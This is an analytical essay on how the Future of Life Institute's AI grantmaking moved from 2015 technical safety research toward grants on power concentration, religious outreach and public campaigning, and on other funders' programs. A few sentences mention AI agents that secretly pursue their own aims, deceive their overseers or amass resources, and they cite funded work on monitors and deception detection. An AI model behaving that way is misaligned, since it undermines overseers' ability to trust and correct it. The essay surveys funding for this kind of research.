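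Mila's simulations test ways to protect voters from deliberate manipulation, which also resembles security, although the 2015 researchers wanted to protect software. Formation Research planned a benchmark to measure whether AI systems help make a power structure permanent. This is a question of validity, because a system that does so may be following its instructions perfectly. Most of Formation's other work is forecasting and threat analysis, so counting the whole project as technical is generous.

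OpenMined is the hardest recipient to classify, and its classification affects the funding shares the most. The table counts its work as economic because a system that pays a newspaper for each query changes who controls data and who earns money from it. Such a system doesn't make an AI model more correct, better behaved, harder to attack or easier to stop. But OpenMined's staff write software, so anyone who defines technical work by the recipient's skills could count it as technical. The Center for AI Safety, Mila and Formation Research together received about 18 percent of the power concentration money, and including OpenMined would raise the technical share to about 48 percent.

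The six designs for global institutions fit the agenda's subject matter, which included how to judge AI policies and whether anyone could check compliance. But the agenda covered policy only as a short-term matter, while FLI's applicants were designing institutions for AGI. Justin Bullock's finished paper also covers how to build an AGI that people can oversee, which belongs in the control category, but FLI funded him to design an agency.

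Nine of the religious projects would write moral principles or guidance, or study AI's effects on subjects such as the family and social justice. The agenda included ethics, but in the form of questions such as who is liable for a car crash and what computer scientists owe the public. A declaration on Islamic principles for AI also answers an ethical question, but the agenda was probably not written with that method in mind. A strict reader could move all nine to "neither" and keep only the Center for AI Safety as technical. The totals would then be one technical grant, 14 economic, legal or ethical grants, and 40 that fit neither.

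The money can be sorted less precisely because almost none of the amounts for the last two calls are public. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) paid out $240,000 through the two calls of February 2024, and its power concentration awards total about $5.64 million. It has published the amount of one stakeholder grant, $200,000 for PauseAI US. If every other grant in those last two calls stayed within the advertised limits, FLI awarded between $7.9 million and $12.4 million across the five calls. The three technical projects received roughly $1 million of that, or between 8 and 13 percent. Including OpenMined would raise the share to between 22 and 34 percent, still far below the 60 percent that computer science projects received in 2015.

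### Three changes that happened separately

FLI's later grantees differed from those of 2015 in what they studied, the questions they asked about it and the kind of work they produced. A project can differ in one of these ways and not the others, as a few examples from both periods show.

| Project | What it studies | Main question | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| André Platzer, 2015 | Aircraft and other controlled systems | Does the system meet its specification? | A verification tool |
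| Michael Webb, 2015 | An automated economy | Who benefits, and how should governments respond? | Economic research |
| Mila | Public debate before an election | Do the defenses work? | Simulations |
| OpenMined | The market for data | Who decides, and who gets paid? | Software |
| Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists | AI companies and governments | Who is gaining influence? | Articles |

Mila's project studies society but still addresses an engineering question, and OpenMined's deals with power and money but still produces software. In FLI's first round, Webb's project had already gone further, studying society rather than machines and who gains from the machines rather than whether they work. According to Open Philanthropy, the 2015 call invited proposals for research centers as well as projects, and the centers were supposed to focus on policy and forecasting, so the selection of Webb's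 project was not an accident of the review.

The development grants don't fit this account well. Patrick Owoche and Nicholas Ngepah asked whether AI reduces maternal deaths, not whether a program meets its specification or who controls it.

The biggest change is in what grantees produce. *And the winners are…* (Tegmark, 2015) announced 37 "research teams" that would study questions in computer science, law, policy and economics. FLI still required a paper from each of the 16 grantees in the February 2024 calls. It then also funded newsrooms and a large software project through the power concentration call. Only two of the 30 projects in the two most recent calls have research as their main product: the Orthodox scholars' study of children and the family, and the survey of where Buddhists might take part in AI safety. Most of the rest would involve teaching, meetings, agreed statements or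 campaigning.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has also extended its support to online creators through its Digital Media Accelerator, which pays them to explain AI's risks on YouTube, TikTok, podcasts and newsletters. They can apply at any time, and FLI looks for people who already have an audience and plan to keep covering the subject. Verification researchers don't need an audience, but under these criteria a video maker with a million subscribers could be a strong applicant even without a degree.

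### Who received the grants

The next table counts grants by the kind of group that received them. FLI doesn't name every stakeholder grantee, so a few entries rely on the project summary.

| Community | Grants | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Religious bodies and scholars | 17 | The Gospel Coalition, Islamic scholars, Reform rabbis |
| AI safety groups and campaigns | 9 | Center for AI Safety, PauseAI US |
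| Law, policy and international relations | 9 | Institute for Law & AI, INHR |
| Researchers in Africa, Asia and Latin America | 7 | Kibabii University, Universidad del Rosario |
| Groups for workers, parents and young people | 5 | National Association of Voice Actors |
| Computer science and AI institutes | 2 | Mila, a research center in Slovenia |
| Newsrooms and magazines | 2 | CalMatters, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists |
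| Others | 8 | OpenMined, Economic Security Project |

Computer science went from the largest group to one of the smallest. Religious groups are now the largest category by number, though none of the 2015 grants went to a religious body or a newsroom. The Institute for Security and Technology appears twice under law and policy, although one of its grants pays for the curriculum for churches and mosques. Classifying that grant by its audience would bring the religious total to 18.

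The ranking by number of projects gives a misleading picture of where the money went. OpenMined alone received more than the $1.5 million maximum that FLI budgeted for all 16 projects in its religious call. The seven researchers in Africa, Asia and Latin America, including those in Ethiopia, Kenya and Colombia, received $105,000 between them, less than the roughly $161,000 that the average computer science project received in 2015.

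### Newcomers and groups FLI already knew

Recipients of a new kind were not always new to AI safety. At least 13 of the 59 grants went to people or groups that already worked mainly on the risks or governance of advanced AI, or that FLI had funded before. Nine of these went to the safety groups and campaigns in the table. Two went to José Villalobos Ruiz and Sumaya Adan, who both worked at AI governance institutes. The other two went to the Collective Intelligence Project and to Organized Intelligence, the Latter-day Saint initiative, both of which FLI had already supported.

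The union grant for Talk to the City, a platform that collects and summarizes what large groups of people think, reached union members who were new to the AI safety debate, probably through an organization that was already part of it. The stakeholder summary does not name the grantee, but it is probably the nonprofit laboratory behind the platform. Future of Life Institute's *AI Objectives Institute* (2023) records $500,000 to that laboratory, which draws on volunteers from leading AI companies.

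Thirteen of 59 is 22 percent, and Open Philanthropy thought that eight of the 37 grants in 2015, also 22 percent, had gone to people in the effective altruism community. The two counts use different definitions, so the match means little. Still, FLI does not seem to have mainly funded people close to it in either period.

Some of the other 46 grantees were new to FLI's concerns but already knew a lot about AI. Mila is one of the world's best-known AI institutes, and its founder, Yoshua Bengio, endorsed FLI's 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in advanced AI development. The voice actors had practical experience of AI because companies were already using it to imitate voices. The congregations, parents and union members whom the grantees hoped to reach were probably the least familiar with the subject, and nobody has published a count of them.

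### A grant and a lasting field

FLI hoped the power concentration projects would be early efforts in "a robust field of research and action." A field needs people who keep working after their first grant ends, find other funders and train newcomers. Finished papers, such as the eight from the development call, are weaker evidence of a field than that continued work, because FLI required each researcher to write one.

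One stakeholder grantee, Blueprint for Free Speech, does appear to have continuing work with unions on workplace AI, beyond publishing a single statement. It describes a project called Workers' Action on Value-Aligned AI, in which it briefs union leaders on AI's risks and surveys their members. The project involves unions in Germany and France, whereas FLI's grant was for Germany and Greece, so the organization may have changed its plan or started a separate project.

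AI and economic power has a research community that doesn't depend on FLI. The European AI & Society Fund's *Announcing the Global AI & Market Power Fellows* reports that 201 applicants competed for eight grants of up to $70,000. The winners' subjects include the finances of generative AI startups, military uses of general-purpose AI and whether algorithms collude in Europe's energy market. About one in 25 applicants succeeded, compared with about one in eight in FLI's February calls. Many more people want to study AI and power than these programs can fund, so a shortage of interested researchers is unlikely to be holding the subject back.

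FLI gives technical researchers more help to stay in the field than it gives most of its newer grantees. FLI says its AI Existential Safety Community offers professors and other AI researchers meetings, an online forum and travel money. It also funds doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers. The closest equivalent in governance is the doctoral fellowship on US-China relations. A pastor who has spent a year writing a curriculum on chatbots has no similar program, so she must ask FLI to renew her grant or wait for another suitable call.

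The effect of a grant ending also depends on the recipient. A computer science professor still has a job, students and a laboratory, but a coalition of parents with one donor may have to close. Large churches and unions are more secure because they have their own members, staff and income, but AI is only one of many things that need their attention.

### A wider idea of the danger

FLI changed its grantmaking partly because it came to worry about harm from AI that works as intended. Understanding such harm requires studying governments, companies and voters as well as machines, and the calls on institutions and power concentration invited that research.

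The Future of Life Institute's concern about power concentration also extended beyond the Futures Program, which ran those calls. In the Outreach Program's request for religious projects, the institute warned that the AI race was concentrating power in fewer hands and that advanced AI could lock in the values of a small secular elite.

FLI was already concerned with society before 2024. It had funded work on taxes, liability and weapons in 2015, and its mission included hopeful visions of the future. In 2024 it added the claim that institutions could be the main source of danger even if the engineers succeeded. That claim explains well why grantees' subjects and questions changed, but not why so few grantees now produce research, since a funder worried about monopolies could have spent all its money on research by economists and lawyers.

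### From research to public influence

The Future of Life Institute wanted its stakeholder call to pressure lawmakers. That aim better explains the podcasts, summits and campaigns, because another paper about the risks will achieve little if lawmakers already understand them.

FLI's other activities also suggest that it is seeking support across the political spectrum. Besides the 2023 letter, it has promoted a call to prohibit superintelligence whose first signatories included Bengio and fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, along with Steve Bannon, Glenn Beck and Susan Rice. According to FLI's *Our work*, it also sent the Trump administration proposals for protecting the presidency from a loss of control over AI and American workers from replacement. An organization that wants a law passed needs allies in both parties, and grants to unions, evangelicals and parents could help FLI find them.

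FLI's grants outside the calls make this explanation less complete. The Federation of American Scientists' *FAS Receives $1.5 Million Grant on The Artificial Intelligence / Global Risk Nexus* (2024) announced an 18-month project to bring together experts on how AI affects nuclear deterrence, bioengineering, autonomous weapons and cybersecurity. The grant was more than six times the total FLI paid through its two February calls. Future of Life Institute's *2024 Grants* also lists support for Anton Korinek, a University of Virginia economist whose work on the economics of transformative AI is close to the opening topics of the 2015 agenda. In 2025 FLI gave general support to CARMA, a group that does research aimed at lowering the risks of transformative AI.

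The same lists include plenty of public and political work. In 2024 FLI supported Encode, a youth movement on AI policy, and Tarbell Grants, which pays journalists to investigate AI. It also funded a leadership project run by the Elders, the group of former statesmen and other public figures that Nelson Mandela founded. In 2025 it funded the Talos Fellowship, which helps people start careers in European AI policy. FLI's direct grants have therefore also moved toward influence, while still paying selected experts for research. The calls make the change look larger than it is because they cover only the part of the budget open to competition.

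### More money for technical work elsewhere

FLI may also have felt free to move to other topics because technical safety research no longer depended on its funding. In 2015, its $6.7 million program was large for what was then a tiny field. In July 2025, the British government's AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, launched its Alignment Project with more than £15 million. The project has since announced 60 awards and increased its total funding to £27 million, roughly five times the size of FLI's 2015 program. Its supporters include Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and the Canadian AI Safety Institute.

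Other funders have programs close to the 2015 categories:

- Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients of more than $5 million. One of them, Apollo Research, is building monitors to catch AI agents that secretly pursue their own aims, which is a form of control. Some of the other money is for biosecurity.
- Schmidt Sciences wants to know why models that pass safety training can still learn goals that fail under pressure or in long conversations, according to Oregon State University's *2026 Science of Trustworthy AI Grant*. That is a validity problem.
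- Schmidt Sciences also offers $300,000 to $1 million per project for methods that detect and reduce deception by AI models, as *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)* explains. The smallest of these grants would be nearly as large as the biggest project grant of 2015.
- Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* includes $1,557,000 for the operating expenses of Timaeus, a group that studies how neural networks develop as they learn.

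A donor usually does less good by giving to a field that several others already fund. Suppose ten strong technical proposals need $300,000 each and other funders can pay for nine. FLI's first $300,000 would pay for the tenth, and its next $300,000 would have to go to a weaker project. If nobody else funds work on AI and political power, that second $300,000 could instead pay for the best proposal in that field.

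There is little sign that growth in other funders' technical programs started FLI's change of direction, though it may have made it easier for FLI to continue. FLI funded its Worldbuilding contest in 2022 and issued the power concentration call in June 2024, a year before the Alignment Project began. FLI also doesn't mention other funders' technical programs as a reason for its choice of topic in any of its last three calls.

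Other funders also supported work on AI and society. The AI Security Institute's *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced* describes awards of up to £200,000 for protecting financial markets, health care and other essential systems from AI-related disruption. The Ford Foundation lists $500,000 from Humanity AI for the Distributed AI Research Institute, which connects researchers who work with local communities. If FLI aimed only to fill gaps, it would eventually have to reconsider its funding for work on power and public engagement as well.

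The wider idea of danger best explains the two calls on institutions and power, and the wish to influence lawmakers best explains the two calls from the Outreach Program. The growth of other funders explains less, and mainly helps explain why FLI's list of programs shows no call for technical AI safety projects since the ten grants of 2018.

### The technical fellowships

FLI has continued to fund technical research, however. It has offered doctoral and postdoctoral fellowships in technical AI existential safety since 2021. The latest deadlines were November 21, 2025 for doctoral students and January 5, 2026 for postdoctoral researchers, four weeks before the deadline for religious projects.

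The fellowship terms cover much of the 2015 agenda, namely its problems of validity and control. As Granted AI reproduces them, the terms invite research on interpretability and verification that would help predict whether a system could cause a catastrophe in situations unlike its training. They also invite research on giving AI systems objectives that don't reward them for deceiving their overseers or amassing resources.

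At the 2021 rate of $50,000 each, 20 FLI doctoral fellows would cost $1 million a year. The three technical grants from the later calls total about the same amount, and they may last several years. Any comparison based only on calls for projects therefore understates FLI's technical work. The fellowships still differ from the 2015 grants, because they support students' training, while the 2015 grants let established researchers hire staff and start new projects.

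FLI's grantmaking page still lists verification, validity, security and control, along with economics and law, as areas its mission motivates. This is weaker evidence than the fellowships because the text may be old. On the page, FLI writes that safety research "may take decades," whereas in the stakeholder call it expected systems that outperform people at virtually every task within five years. The difference suggests that FLI has not rewritten the page recently.

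FLI has also paid for technical work that serves its newer aims. In 2024 it joined a Survival and Flourishing Fund round on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, which are mechanisms built into AI chips to show that their owners are following agreed rules, or to enforce those rules. If two governments agreed to limit the size of training runs, chips that could prove they had not been used in a larger run would let each government check the other without reading its secret code. Engineers would have to verify the mechanism and secure it against tampering, and the governments would still have to agree on the limit.
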